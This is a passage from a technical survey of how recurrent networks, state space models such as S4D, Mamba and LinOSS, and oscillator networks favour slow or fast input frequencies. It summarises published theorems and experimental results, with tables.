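where v is the variance of the starting recurrent weights before the usual scaling by the network's width. The network is stable only if v is below 1, so the speed eventually falls exponentially with the delay. For v = 0.3, the weight for an input five steps back learns 44 times as slowly as the weight for the current input. Ten steps back, it learns about 9,600 times as slowly. Vanishing gradients have the same origin.

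Emami and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network with 1,000 units to reproduce its input after a fixed delay, using sequences of 20 steps. Its test error rose with the delay, while an ordinary filter, whose weights all learn at the same speed, did almost equally well at every delay. The recurrent network could represent long delays, so the rise in error comes from its inductive bias.

Whether the preference helps depends on the amount of data. In another experiment, the models decoded a monkey's reaching movements from the activity of 52 neurons. The table shows the share of variance each model explained in new data, for each of the two directions of movement.

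| Training data | Recurrent network | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 0.60 and 0.43 | 0.59 and 0.39 |
| About 51 minutes | 0.65 and 0.59 | 0.66 and 0.60 |

The preference for recent inputs kept the network from fitting accidental patterns in older inputs when there was little data, but it made real patterns in them harder to learn when there was more. The differences are small, particularly with the full recording, but they are in the direction predicted by the theory.

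Gradient descent can also keep a recurrent network from learning to use its memory in ways that fail on longer sequences. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) considers a linear network with more units than the training sequences have steps, and a target that depends only on the current input. Such a network can fit every training sequence but make errors on longer ones, because it can still respond to inputs from further back than any training sequence reaches. The paper proves that gradient descent converges to solutions that work at any length, assuming unlimited training data and particular starting weights. In experiments, the same tendency appeared with standard starting weights and with targets that required memory. It also appeared in GRU and LSTM networks, which are nonlinear and use trainable gates to control how much of their state they keep.

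## State space models and the frequencies they can learn

Gradient descent can create new oscillations in a linear recurrent network, but in the state space models used for long sequences, it seems to leave oscillation frequencies close to their starting values. Yu, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (2024) that this gives the models a lasting bias toward slow patterns in their input.

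### A bank of filters

A state space model alternates linear recurrent layers with nonlinear ones. Because the recurrence is linear, a computer can process a whole sequence in parallel. In the diagonal version, of which S4D is the standard example, the state coordinates don't affect each other. Each coordinate h is a complex number, which is a pair of real numbers, and follows

dh/dt = (−r + iy) × h + u,

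where u is the input. After a brief input, h rotates at the rate y and shrinks at the rate r, so each coordinate is an oscillating unit with its own frequency and damping. The output is the real part of the sum of c × h over all coordinates, plus a constant D times the current input. The complex number c combines the coordinate's input and output weights.

If the input is a wave of frequency s, the output is a wave of the same frequency with a different size and phase. The transfer function gives this change for every frequency:

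G(s) = D + sum over coordinates of c/(r + i(s − y)).

Frequencies are in radians per unit of time, so one cycle per unit of time is a frequency of 2π. Each coordinate's term has size |c|/√(r² + (s − y)²), which is largest when s equals y. With r = 0.5 and |c| = 1, the size is 2 when s equals y, 0.1 when they differ by 10, and 0.01 when they differ by 100. Each coordinate is therefore a filter centred on the frequency y, and r sets its width.

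A model with only slow filters can still output fast waves, because D passes every frequency equally, but it can't treat one fast wave differently from another. Yu and colleagues therefore define frequency bias by how much the transfer function varies within a band of given width. A model is biased towards low frequencies if the variation is larger near zero frequency than far from it. The model needs this variation on sequential CIFAR-10, where it receives a photograph one pixel at a time. Removing D reduced accuracy by less than 2%, but removing the filters made the model fail completely.

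### Why the centres start low

The usual starting values come from HiPPO, a method for compressing an input's past into the coefficients of a series of polynomials. In the common diagonal version, every r is 0.5 and the centres are 0, ±π, ±2π and so on. With 64 coordinates, the highest centre is 32π, or about 100. Yu and colleagues prove that such a model's transfer function varies little above a frequency proportional to the number of coordinates.

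Whether 100 is a low frequency depends on how often the input is sampled. A sequence sampled at intervals of Δ can represent frequencies up to π/Δ. For Δ = 0.001, this limit is about 3,100, so the centres cover only the lowest 3% of the range. HiPPO sets the centres without using the data. Liu and Li (2025), in *Autocorrelation Matters*, criticise it for not accounting for how the input's values are related over time.

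### The gradient on a centre

Training can change the centres, so low starting values alone wouldn't make the bias permanent. If a training step raises one centre y slightly, the filter's whole response curve shifts towards higher frequencies, and the response at any frequency s changes in proportion to the curve's slope there. Far from the centre, the curve is almost flat, so the response hardly changes.

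Yu and colleagues make this exact in their first theorem. Let E(s) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the real part of the transfer function at frequency s. Then

derivative of the loss by y = integral over all s of E(s) × K(s).

With d = s − y for the distance from the centre and c = p + iq, the kernel is

K(s) = [q × (d² − r²) + 2 × p × r × d]/(r² + d²)².

Like the correlation rule, this multiplies an error signal by a weighting and adds up the products, but over frequencies instead of examples. The theorem applies to every filter in a deep network, as long as E(s) exists and grows more slowly than |s|. The table gives K for r = 0.5 and a coefficient of size 1.

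| Distance from the centre | K, purely imaginary c | K, purely real c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

With an imaginary coefficient, K falls off as 1/s², where s is the distance from the filter's own frequency. An error at that frequency therefore counts 40,000 times as much as an equal error 100 away, and all the frequencies more than 100 away together make up only 0.5% of K's total size. With a real coefficient, K falls off faster, as 1/s³. Adam would enlarge a small gradient, but it can't change each frequency's share of it.

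The distance d matters only relative to r, the rate at which the network's patterns fade. In the oscillating-filter experiment by Bordelon and colleagues, that rate was about 1 and the target frequency was 1 away. With r = 1, d = 1 and c = 1, the kernel is 0.5, close to its maximum of 0.65, so the target could give the network a strong signal.

Yu and colleagues showed how a filter can get stuck by training one, with r = 1 and a real coefficient, to match a target transfer function with a large peak at −50 and a peak 25 times smaller at 50. Because each peak's effect on the filter falls off with the cube of its distance, a filter that started above about 24.5 moved to the small peak, although matching the large one would have reduced the loss much more. The target also had ripples near zero, only 5% as high as the small peak, and filters that entered this region stayed there.

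### Three waves and a thousand pixels

To test for the bias in a trained model, Yu and colleagues added three waves together, cos(x), cos(16x) and cos(256x), each with its own amplitude. They trained an S4D model to estimate the three amplitudes from the sum, given as a sequence. The model estimated the amplitude of the slowest wave much more accurately than that of the fastest.

This result resembles the ten-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues, but their network had to produce an oscillating output, whereas the S4D model receives the oscillation as input. Each amplitude the S4D model must output is a linear function of the whole input sequence, and the fast wave's amplitude is as smooth a function as the slow wave's. Spectral bias in the earlier sense therefore would not make the fast wave's amplitude harder to learn.

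On sequential CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues measured how much the parameters changed over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The centres changed by an average of 1.43%. The c coefficients changed by 118%, D by 89%, and the decay rates r by about 100,000%.

The first number fits the theorem, but the last one complicates the explanation. A positive decay rate can't shrink by more than 100%, so some rates must have grown enormously. A filter with r = 500 is so wide that its kernel barely falls between the centre (4 millionths) and a distance of 100 (3.6 millionths). Such a filter receives a tiny signal from distant frequencies. It can also respond to fast waves without moving its centre, but it can't tell them apart well.

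Another experiment by Yu and colleagues makes it less likely that the centres stayed put because they were already in good places. A smaller model, trained on grey versions of the same images, was most accurate when its starting centres were spread four times as widely as usual. At least for that model, a better arrangement evidently existed, and ordinary training from the usual centres didn't reach the same accuracy.

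The bias also appeared in video. A model with HiPPO starting values had to continue videos of two moving digits, a slow blue one and a red one ten times as fast. It could predict only the blue digit. After Yu and colleagues moved every centre 200 further from zero, the model predicted the red digit well and distorted the blue one.

### Two ways to change the bias

The simpler control multiplies all the starting centres by a number α. Values above 1 spread the filters over higher frequencies, and values below 1 crowd them around zero. The number of filters stays the same, so a larger α leaves wider gaps between them. With α = 10, neighbouring centres are about 31 apart, while each filter starts with r = 0.5. If α is too large, some filters lie so far above the frequencies in the sampled sequence that they contribute almost nothing. The largest useful α is therefore smaller for models with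 more coordinates or longer time steps.

The other control changes how much each frequency counts. For a single filter with a known target, a Sobolev loss does this by multiplying the squared error at frequency s by (1 + |s|)^(2β), so a positive β gives errors at high frequencies more weight. A deep model has hundreds of filter banks with no known targets, so Yu and colleagues can't compute this loss. They instead multiply each transfer function by (1 + |s|)^β, which multiplies K by the same factor. For a filter centred at zero, β = 1 raises the kernel at frequency 100 from 0.0001 to about 0.01 and leaves its value at the centre unchanged. In the two-peak example with β = 2, every filter reached one of the peaks, and more of them reached the large one.

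Changing β can help a filter's centre frequency move, but it doesn't place any filters at new frequencies before training. It also amplifies fast noise as much as fast signals.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of both controls on images. They trained a one-layer S4D model without D to reproduce photographs of faces, feeding in each image row by row as one long sequence, and then tested it on stripes. Horizontal stripes become a slow wave in the sequence because brightness is constant within each row, while vertical stripes become a fast wave. The table shows the share of the slow stripes that remained in the output, divided by the share of the fast stripes that remained.

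| α | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 million | 120,000 | 174 |
| 1 | 490,000 | 17,600 | 57 |
| 10 | 97,000 | 607 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.0038 | 0.000006 |

The standard model (α = 1, β = 0) preserved slow stripes 17,600 times as well as fast ones. Lowering α or β strengthened this bias, raising either weakened it, and α = 100 with β = 0 reversed it. A perfect copy of the input would preserve both kinds of stripes equally, giving a ratio of 1, so the model removes stripes only because it copies some frequencies badly. The test measures the model's transfer function fairly directly because the model had one layer and no nonlinear activation function.

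The two controls also reversed the model's frequency preference in the three-wave task. With α = 100 and β = 1, the model captured a fast wave relatively well but not the slowest one.

Practical tasks need much smaller changes. The Long-Range Arena contains six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. With α between 3 and 5 and a trainable β, S4D averaged 88.26% accuracy, compared with 84.89% for the original S4D and 87.46% for S5, the best earlier model in the comparison. Yu and colleagues also changed the model's size for two of the tasks, so α and β may not account for all of the improvement.

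High scores on these tasks don't necessarily require long memory. In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025), Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues examined S4D models trained on sequential CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The impulse responses had peaks at intervals of 32 steps, so the models were mostly combining each pixel with its neighbours in nearby rows. A model retrained with impulse responses only 32 steps long was just as accurate.

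### The step size moves every filter

A filter's centre can stay fixed while the frequency it responds to changes. The model converts its continuous equations into steps of length Δ, so a filter with centre y rotates by Δ × y per input. S4D also trains Δ, so it can rescale all the frequencies in a filter bank at once. The 1.43% doesn't include this change, so the models' effective frequencies may have moved more than that number suggests. However, changing Δ can't move one filter independently of the others in its bank, and it also changes their decay per step.

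Solozabal and colleagues show that the starting frequencies are sensitive to Δ. If 32 filters have centres 0, π, 2π, ..., 31π, they cover the lowest 3% of the frequencies that a sequence can represent when Δ = 0.001, and the lowest 78% when Δ = 0.025. When Δ = 0.1, the filter centred at 20π rotates by a full turn per step, which looks the same as no rotation. This effect, called aliasing, makes 12 of the 32 filters duplicate the frequencies of others.

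To avoid both problems, Solozabal and colleagues space the rotations per step evenly around the circle, whatever the step size. They also shift each filter bank slightly so that the banks don't duplicate each other. Their model was the first to learn the 65,536-step version of Path-X from scratch, reaching 87.89% accuracy. When tested after training on spoken words resampled at half the original rate, it scored 93.85%, about two points more than S4D with the usual starting values. At the original rate it had no advantage, and on sequential CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse. Covering all frequencies evenly seems to help mainly when nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

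### When the starting frequencies matter most

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, connect the filters to the number of examples a model needs. They hold the filters fixed and use the filtered sequence as features for a kernel predictor, which needs fewer examples to learn modes with larger eigenvalues. For long sequences of uncorrelated inputs, the kernel's modes are approximately waves, and each eigenvalue is proportional to the squared size of the transfer function at that wave's frequency. For the single filter with r = 0.5, the eigenvalue is about 400 times larger at the centre than at a distance of 10 from it.

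They then estimated which frequencies distinguish the classes in the training data, and placed the first layer's starting centres there. In deep models, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points with 1% of the training data. With all the data, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. On sequential images of handwritten digits, with about 2% of the data, the model with matched centres reached 80% accuracy after 20 epochs instead of 34. After 100 epochs, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.12 points.

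Longer training closed the gap, which suggests that the bias isn't permanent and that a filter's starting frequency isn't a hard limit. The ordinary model may have caught up by widening its filters, changing its step sizes or using its other layers. Chen and Chen didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Transformers that forecast time series can also have a bias toward slow input waves, as Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. A model that grouped its inputs into patches of 16 values largely missed the fast part of a signal, while a version with patches of one value captured it better.

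### Models whose coefficients depend on the input

Mamba and Mamba-2, two widely used state space models, recompute some of their coefficients for each token. The theorem of Yu and colleagues doesn't carry over directly, because a transfer function describes a system with fixed coefficients. Liang and Song (2026) explain in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* that the state in both models only decays, although the rate can vary from token to token. In the notation used above, every y is fixed at zero, so the state has no centres to train.

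If the coefficients are fixed and a state keeps 90% of its value per step, a constant input of 1 builds the state up to 10, but an input alternating between 1 and −1 builds it up to only about 0.53. The state therefore responds 19 times as strongly to the slow input. Doubling the step size makes the state keep 81% and reduces this ratio to about 9.5, but no step size can make the response to the alternating input the stronger one. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) reports a similar result for trained models, in which the input-dependent step size rescales the existing modes without creating new ones.

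Measurements on a trained Mamba-2 model agree with this. In *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2*, Shin, Kim and Park (2026) found that most of the model's filters were smooth and that their outputs contained mainly low frequencies, though the output spectra came from a single sentence. Many filters also did nearly the same thing. Shin and colleagues built a version that adjusts the step size according to how far a token differs from the average of the tokens so far. The adjustment usually lengthened the step and shifted the outputs towards higher frequencies. Average accuracy on eight language tasks was 42.91% with the adjustment and 41.11% without it.

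Mamba can still use fast patterns with a smooth filter, because the weight with which each token enters the state also depends on the input. If that weight changes sign together with an alternating input, the products of weight and input are all positive and add up in a slowly decaying state. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, found that trained Mamba models use different modes for different inputs. The input-dependent entry weights caused most of this difference, and the step size caused almost none.

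*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) describes a related weakness in models including Mamba, whose memories either fade exponentially or become too smooth. The paper proposes making one state channel keep everything and another keep nothing, which improved Mamba's recall of stored pairs. The channel that keeps nothing passes on the current input, so it treats all frequencies alike.

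Mamba-2 also favours slow patterns, but for a different reason from S4D. S4D can represent other frequency centres, but training seldom moves it to them, while Mamba-2 has no centres that training can move. Chen and Chen leave a theory of the bias in such models as an open problem.

Designers also disagree about whether the frequencies should depend on the input. *TIDES* (2026) lets the decay rates vary but keeps the frequencies fixed, on the grounds that the model would otherwise redefine its modes at every token. Mamba-3 lets the frequencies vary by rotating its state through an angle computed from each token. Training adjusts the weights that compute this angle, so the gradient on a fixed centre frequency doesn't describe how Mamba-3 learns its frequencies.

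## Networks of oscillating units on digits, speech and long sequences

Sequence models usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what oscillation contributes. *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits* (Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmonic oscillator recurrent network (HORN), in which a single number determines whether the units oscillate.

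### Turning the oscillation off

Each unit behaves like a weight on a spring. It has a displacement x and a velocity y, and at every step

new y = y + α × tanh(input) − 2γ × y − ω² × x

new x = x + new y.

Here ω is the unit's natural frequency in radians per step, γ is its damping, and α sets how strongly the input drives it. The tanh function keeps the drive between −1 and 1. The input is a weighted sum of the external signal and the velocities of all units, plus the unit's own displacement times a feedback weight. Training adjusts the weights but leaves ω, γ and α at their initial values. Coupling the units through their velocities seems to matter little, since *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) found that units coupled through their displacements behaved similarly.

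A unit oscillates if its damping γ is less than roughly ω. With more damping, it returns to rest without oscillating, like a leaky unit. The table shows both cases for a natural frequency of one cycle per 28 steps (ω = 0.224). The responses are for small inputs to a unit without recurrent connections, and are given relative to the unit's response to a constant input.

| | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
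| Response to a constant input | 1 | 1 |
| Response to a wave with a period of 28 steps | 11.2 | 0.45 |
| Response to a wave with a period of 14 steps | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Steps until a trace shrinks by a factor of e | 99 | 8 |

Effenberger and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of the three numbers. Low damping worked best, and accuracy dropped once γ exceeded ω. Extra damping also shortens the memory, in this example from 99 steps to 8, so that drop alone doesn't prove that oscillation helps. But accuracy also dropped at low ω. As long as a unit oscillates, only γ determines how fast it fades, so lowering ω slows the oscillation without shortening the memory. Memory length therefore can't be the whole explanation.

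### Small networks and noisy digits

In the main task, the network receives a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, row by row, and has to name it after the last of the 784 pixels. Effenberger and colleagues compared HORNs with four other recurrent networks with about as many trainable parameters. One used plain tanh units, one used leaky units, and two were gated networks (a GRU and an LSTM).

| Network | Units at about 2,500 parameters | Units at about 10,000 parameters | Numbers in the state of the larger network |
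|---|---|---|---|
| HORN | 43 | 94 | 188 |
| Plain tanh | 43 | 94 | 94 |
| Leaky | 43 | 94 | 94 |
| GRU | 25 | 54 | 54 |
| LSTM | 22 | 47 | 94 |

Each network's settings were tuned separately, and ten copies of it were trained from different random weights for 100 passes through the data. The HORNs learned faster and reached higher accuracy, most clearly when the networks were small. They also had an advantage not shown by the parameter count, because each of their units stores two numbers, making their state twice as large as the leaky network's.

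Noise widened the gap. In one test, the noise added to each pixel had a standard deviation as large as the range from black to white. HORNs lost accuracy gradually as the noise increased, and also performed better when the noise in testing differed from the noise in training. One would expect this from the table, because random pixel noise contains all frequencies equally and a lightly damped unit lets through only a narrow band of them.

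Effenberger and colleagues report the same advantage for recognising spoken digits and for predicting the Mackey-Glass series, a standard artificial time series, again mainly in small networks. But a well-tuned leaky network sometimes did well on the digits too. They explain that leaky units and oscillators both add a small change to their old state at each step, which keeps gradients stable, whereas a plain tanh unit replaces its old state entirely. So part of the HORNs' lead over the plain network does not come from oscillation.

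They conclude that the cerebral cortex probably also uses its oscillations for computation. The evidence is indirect. Oscillation helps the simulated networks, and their activity resembles recordings from the cortex in several ways.

### What the preferred frequency selects

On the digits, the best natural frequency was close to one cycle per 28 steps. The images are 28 pixels wide, so a vertical stroke produces one pulse every 28 steps, once per row. A unit tuned to this frequency builds up a large oscillation when a stroke continues from row to row. The search over ω therefore gives the network a stroke detector before gradient descent changes any weights.

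Training can still retune a unit through feedback from its own displacement. For small signals, this feedback acts like a change in spring stiffness. In a network of 94 units with α = 0.3, a feedback weight of 1 lengthens the period from 28 steps to about 45, and −1 shortens it to about 22. But when Effenberger and colleagues removed each unit's feedback from its own displacement and velocity, performance fell only slightly, so retuning doesn't seem to be essential. Input from the other units matters more. Before training, each unit responded best near its natural frequency. After training, its responses had several peaks that were hard to predict, because it also received the oscillations of all the other units.

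When all units have the same frequency, they initially oscillate almost in unison, and training first has to make their responses differ. Effenberger and colleagues also built networks in which every unit had its own frequency, damping and drive. These units already respond differently to the same digit before training, so gradient descent has more distinct signals to use. On ordinary digits, the mixed networks performed only as well as uniform ones with a well-chosen frequency, but they tolerated noise better and didn't require a search for the right frequency.

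Networks with two layers of 32 units did best when the upper layer oscillated more slowly than the lower one, and one network whose layers had the same frequencies failed to learn. Random delays on the connections also helped, much as they did in the spiking networks of Hammouamri and colleagues.

### Shuffled pixels

If the advantage came only from the rhythm of strokes, it should disappear without that rhythm. The usual test is to apply the same random permutation to the pixels of every image. This loses no information, because each pixel still arrives at a fixed time, but it scatters neighbouring pixels over the sequence, and no frequency stands out.

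The HORNs kept their noise tolerance on shuffled digits. As expected, a single preferred frequency was less useful. Networks with mixed frequencies learned faster and performed better than uniform networks with the best settings.

In another experiment, Effenberger and colleagues showed the whole image at once to a 14 × 14 grid of units, each receiving four pixels, and read the answer 150 steps later. Accuracy was similar for normal images (90.21%) and shuffled ones (90.48%), but only the networks trained on normal images learned connections whose strength depended on the distance between units. This pattern suits images made of continuous strokes.

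An earlier oscillator network provides more numbers for shuffled pixels. Rusch and Mishra (2020) introduced it in *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (coRNN)*. Its units follow

acceleration = tanh(weighted sum of positions, velocities and inputs) − γ × position − ε × velocity,

where γ now sets the frequency and ε the damping. The table shows the best published test accuracy of several networks in per cent.

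| Network | Parameters | Pixels in order | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 270,000 | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| GRU | 200,000 | 99.1 | 94.1 |
| Antisymmetric | 10,000 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Orthogonal | 137,000 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| coRNN | 134,000 | 99.4 | 97.3 |

coRNN's lead over the gated networks is several times larger when the pixels are shuffled, which leaves no rhythm to match. Something other than resonance with the input must therefore be helping, most likely long memory. Results from the antisymmetric and orthogonal networks support this explanation. Their recurrent weights are constrained so that the state mostly rotates instead of fading, and both also beat the gated networks on shuffled pixels.

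There may be no real difference between coRNN and the orthogonal network. Over ten training runs, coRNN averaged 96.10% on shuffled pixels, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points. That average is below the orthogonal network's best result.

### How the error signal survives a long sequence

Rusch and Mishra designed coRNN to prevent exploding and vanishing gradients, and they prove bounds on both. In a simulation with steps of length Δt, they show that each state-to-state derivative has a size of at most about

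1 + 3 × Δtʳ,

where r lies between ½ and 1 and is larger if the recurrent weights are smaller. For Δt = 0.01 and a sequence of 100 steps, the derivatives can multiply to at most 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19, if r = 1. This requires tiny weights, though: the weights from all positions to any one unit must add up to no more than 0.01 in absolute value. With r = ½ they can add up to 9.1, but then the bound is 1.3¹⁰⁰, about 250 billion, which hardly rules out explosion. Rusch and Mishra approximate the product by 1 + 3 × (number of steps) × Δtʳ, which gives 31 here and is far too small when r = ½. In their experiments, they checked that the weights satisfied the condition for r = ½. Training worked without clipping large gradients, so the networks evidently behaved much better than this bound guarantees.

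The analysis of vanishing gradients shows that an early step contributes an amount of order Δt^1.5 to the gradient, however early it is. At Δt = 0.01, this is about 0.001.

Neither bound depends much on oscillation. In the main proof, γ and ε are 1 and the whole sequence lasts one unit of time, so an isolated unit completes only about a seventh of a cycle. Each small step leaves the state almost unchanged, which keeps the gradient from vanishing, and the same is true of leaky units that take small steps.

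Oscillation matters more once a unit goes through many cycles. Resonate-and-fire neurons, a spiking version of the oscillating unit, show why. In a common form, the state u is a complex number and follows

new u = u + δ × ((b + iω) × u + input),

where δ is the step length and b is negative if there is damping. Each step multiplies the old state by a factor of size √((1 + δb)² + (δω)²), and the error signal on its way back shrinks or grows by the same factor. With δ = 0.01 and ω = 10, an undamped neuron (b = 0) would enlarge the signal twelvefold over 500 steps. At b = −1, only 8% of the signal would be left. In between, at

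b = (−1 + √(1 − δ²ω²))/δ,

which is about −0.50, the signal turns but keeps its size.

Higuchi, Kairat and colleagues use this boundary in *Balanced Resonate-and-Fire Neurons* (2024) to set each neuron's damping according to its frequency. Effenberger and colleagues cite the work as evidence that oscillation improves spiking networks too.

A leaky unit can pass the error signal back without loss only if its decay factor is exactly 1, in which case it adds up all its past inputs with equal weight. An oscillating unit can pass the signal back without loss at any frequency. A network of oscillators can therefore have many kinds of lossless memory, each responding to a different pattern in time, while a network of independent leaky units has only one kind.

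Long memory helped coRNN most when the useful input came early. In one task, the network received a photograph over 32 steps, then 968 steps of noise. coRNN classified 59.0% of the photographs correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best competitor and 11.6% for an LSTM. On film reviews, it had almost no advantage. Its best result was 87.4% and the LSTM's was 86.8%, but coRNN averaged only 86.65% over ten runs.

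coRNN's design hurts its predictions of chaotic series. Two nearly identical histories of a chaotic system soon lead to very different futures, so a good predictor must amplify small differences. The bounds that control coRNN's gradients also limit how fast its states can move apart. In a test with a simplified model of the atmosphere, an LSTM made better predictions than coRNN in the chaotic regime.

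### Oscillators without damping

Rusch and Rus (2024) simplify the oscillator further in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*. In their model, LinOSS, the units of a layer don't affect each other, and the recurrence has neither a tanh nor a damping term:

acceleration = −A × position + weighted input.

The number A, which training adjusts, sets the frequency. As in other state space models, nonlinear functions between the layers combine the units.

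The equation has no damping, but the simulation can add some. One version, LinOSS-IMEX, uses the same symplectic Euler method as the adaptive neurons of Baronig and colleagues, and its units retain past input without decay. The other version, LinOSS-IM, computes each new velocity from the new position. If a unit turns by an angle θ per step, its swing is multiplied by cos θ at each step. A unit with a period of 63 steps keeps 73% of its swing per cycle, while one with a period of 8 steps keeps 6%. LinOSS-IM is therefore biased toward slow patterns, because its memory of fast ones decays sooner.

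The table compares both versions with other models. The second column shows the average accuracy on six classification tasks with sequences of about 400 to 18,000 steps. The third shows the squared error, multiplied by 100, in estimating heart rate from almost 50,000 steps of wrist sensor data.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Heart rate error |
|---|---|---|
| LinOSS-IM | 67.8 | 6.4 |
| LinOSS-IMEX | 65.0 | 7.5 |
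| Log-NCDE | 64.3 | 9.6 |
| S6 | 62.0 | 12.9 |
| S5 | 61.8 | 12.6 |
| LRU | 61.7 | 12.2 |
| Mamba | 58.6 | 10.7 |

This doesn't show that oscillation is responsible for the lead. S5 and LRU have complex states, so their units can oscillate too, yet they did no better on the six tasks than S6, whose states only decay. The LinOSS models must owe their results to something more specific, perhaps their stability for any positive A, which lets training choose the frequencies freely. Even so, S5 did best on one of three tasks with brain recordings, LRU on classifying heartbeats, and Log-NCDE on measuring alcohol content.

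The two versions differ mainly on one dataset, which records the movements of worms over about 18,000 steps. LinOSS-IM, which forgets, scored 95.0% and LinOSS-IMEX, which does not, scored 80.0%, so forgetting apparently helps there. When the task was to predict an oscillation that never fades, LinOSS-IMEX's final error was less than an eighth of LinOSS-IM's.

Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025) point out in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* that both versions tie the damping to the frequency. Their model, D-LinOSS, adds a trainable damping term G, which makes a unit keep a fraction

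1/√(1 + Δt × G)

of its size per step, whatever its frequency. To show why this matters, they trained all three models on a target without any oscillation, a state that keeps 80% of its value per step. The typical error was 0.00008 for D-LinOSS, ten times as much for LinOSS-IM and 31 times as much for LinOSS-IMEX. Units that have to oscillate can approximate plain decay only by combining several swings, so here the oscillation is a handicap.

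Separate damping made much less difference on recorded data. D-LinOSS averaged 68.0% on the six classification tasks, compared with 67.8% for LinOSS-IM. Its heart rate error was 6.16 instead of 6.4, with a standard deviation of 0.73 between runs. D-LinOSS does save the user from choosing between two versions of LinOSS.

### Random oscillators

As with the single spiking neuron, the results so far don't show whether oscillation helps by shaping the gradient or by giving the units more useful responses. Reservoir computing can separate the two effects. A reservoir is a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only a linear output layer that takes the network's state as input. The gradient can't select features inside the reservoir, so any advantage of oscillation there must come from the units' responses.

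Ceni, Cossu and colleagues (2024) turned coRNN into a reservoir in *Random Oscillators Network for Time Series Processing*. Each unit has its own frequency and damping. They report that it did much better than other random networks on tasks requiring long memory, did only slightly worse than fully trained networks, and trained up to 100 times faster.

Random weights reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others, though. Another group later measured accuracies of 95.4% for 800 random oscillators on digits with the pixels in order, 91.3% on shuffled digits and 38.5% on the photographs followed by noise. The fully trained coRNN reached 99.4%, 97.3% and 59.0% with at most 256 units. Oscillators with random weights evidently provide many of the features needed for digits but far fewer of those needed for photographs.

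Ceni and colleagues also found that random oscillators predicted chaotic series better than fully trained recurrent networks did, although coRNN had done worse than an LSTM on such a task. So oscillation alone doesn't prevent a network from predicting chaos. *Frequency-Based Reservoir computing* (2026) uses units that can oscillate and are nonlinear even on their own. It reports that accurate prediction required noise, which starts oscillations in fast units and disturbs the rhythm of slow ones.

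*Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (Micheli, Gallicchio and Tomen, 2026), by the group that measured the random oscillators, compares oscillating and leaky units directly. In its reservoir, leaky spiking neurons receive the input and exchange spikes with a second population. That population consists of resonate-and-fire neurons with various frequencies in one version and leaky neurons with various time constants in the other. Both versions had the same number of neurons, and the researchers tuned the leaky one separately for each dataset by trying 80 to 100 random settings. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

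| Task | Neurons per population | Resonant | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel by pixel | 800 | 93.6 | 67.0 |
| Spoken digits | 3,000 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| Vibration recordings | 800 | 69.7 | 67.2 |
| Hand gestures | 3,000 | 71.8 | 73.5 |

The difference is large on both digit tasks, and training can't have caused it. A lack of memory doesn't explain it either. With the settings chosen for the pixel task, the potential of a typical leaky neuron that doesn't spike takes about 1,060 steps to shrink by a factor of e, longer than the whole image. But a neuron with such slow decay adds up all the pixels almost equally, so it retains little about when each one arrived.

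Oscillation gave no advantage on hand gestures. Micheli and colleagues suggest that gestures differ more in their path through space than in their rhythm. They also measured how well the untrained states grouped the examples by class, and the resonant reservoir scored higher on all four datasets. But this score doesn't predict the gain in accuracy very well. Its relative increase was by far the largest for the vibration recordings, where accuracy rose by less than three points.

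The resonant reservoir also tolerated noise much better than the leaky one. When Micheli and colleagues added weak noise to the test digits, with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range, the resonant reservoir got 77.2% right, while the leaky one fell to 12.5%, close to chance.

The same selectivity became a weakness when the input changed speed. Speeding up the digits by 10% cut the resonant reservoir's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.2%, and the leaky one's from 67.0% to 25.4%. Each image has 28 rows, so by the end a unit tuned to the old rhythm is about two and a half cycles out of step with the new one. On the vibration recordings, both reservoirs lost about 12 points. Micheli and colleagues expect that either kind would need retraining or adaptation to work at a new speed.

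## Parity and counting: what a rotating state lets a network generalise to

The oscillating units described so far turn at a steady rate regardless of the input. If each input instead determines how far the state turns, the network can use the state to count.

In parity, the simplest counting task, a network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, and knowing all the bits but one gives no information about it. A network can get short strings right without learning the rule, for example by memorising which counts up to 40 are odd. The usual test is therefore length generalisation, meaning correct answers on strings longer than any seen in training. Training loss does not distinguish a network that works at every length from one that fails as soon as the strings are longer than those in training.

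### Half a turn for every 1

To compute parity step by step, a network only needs to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each 1 flips this stored value, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

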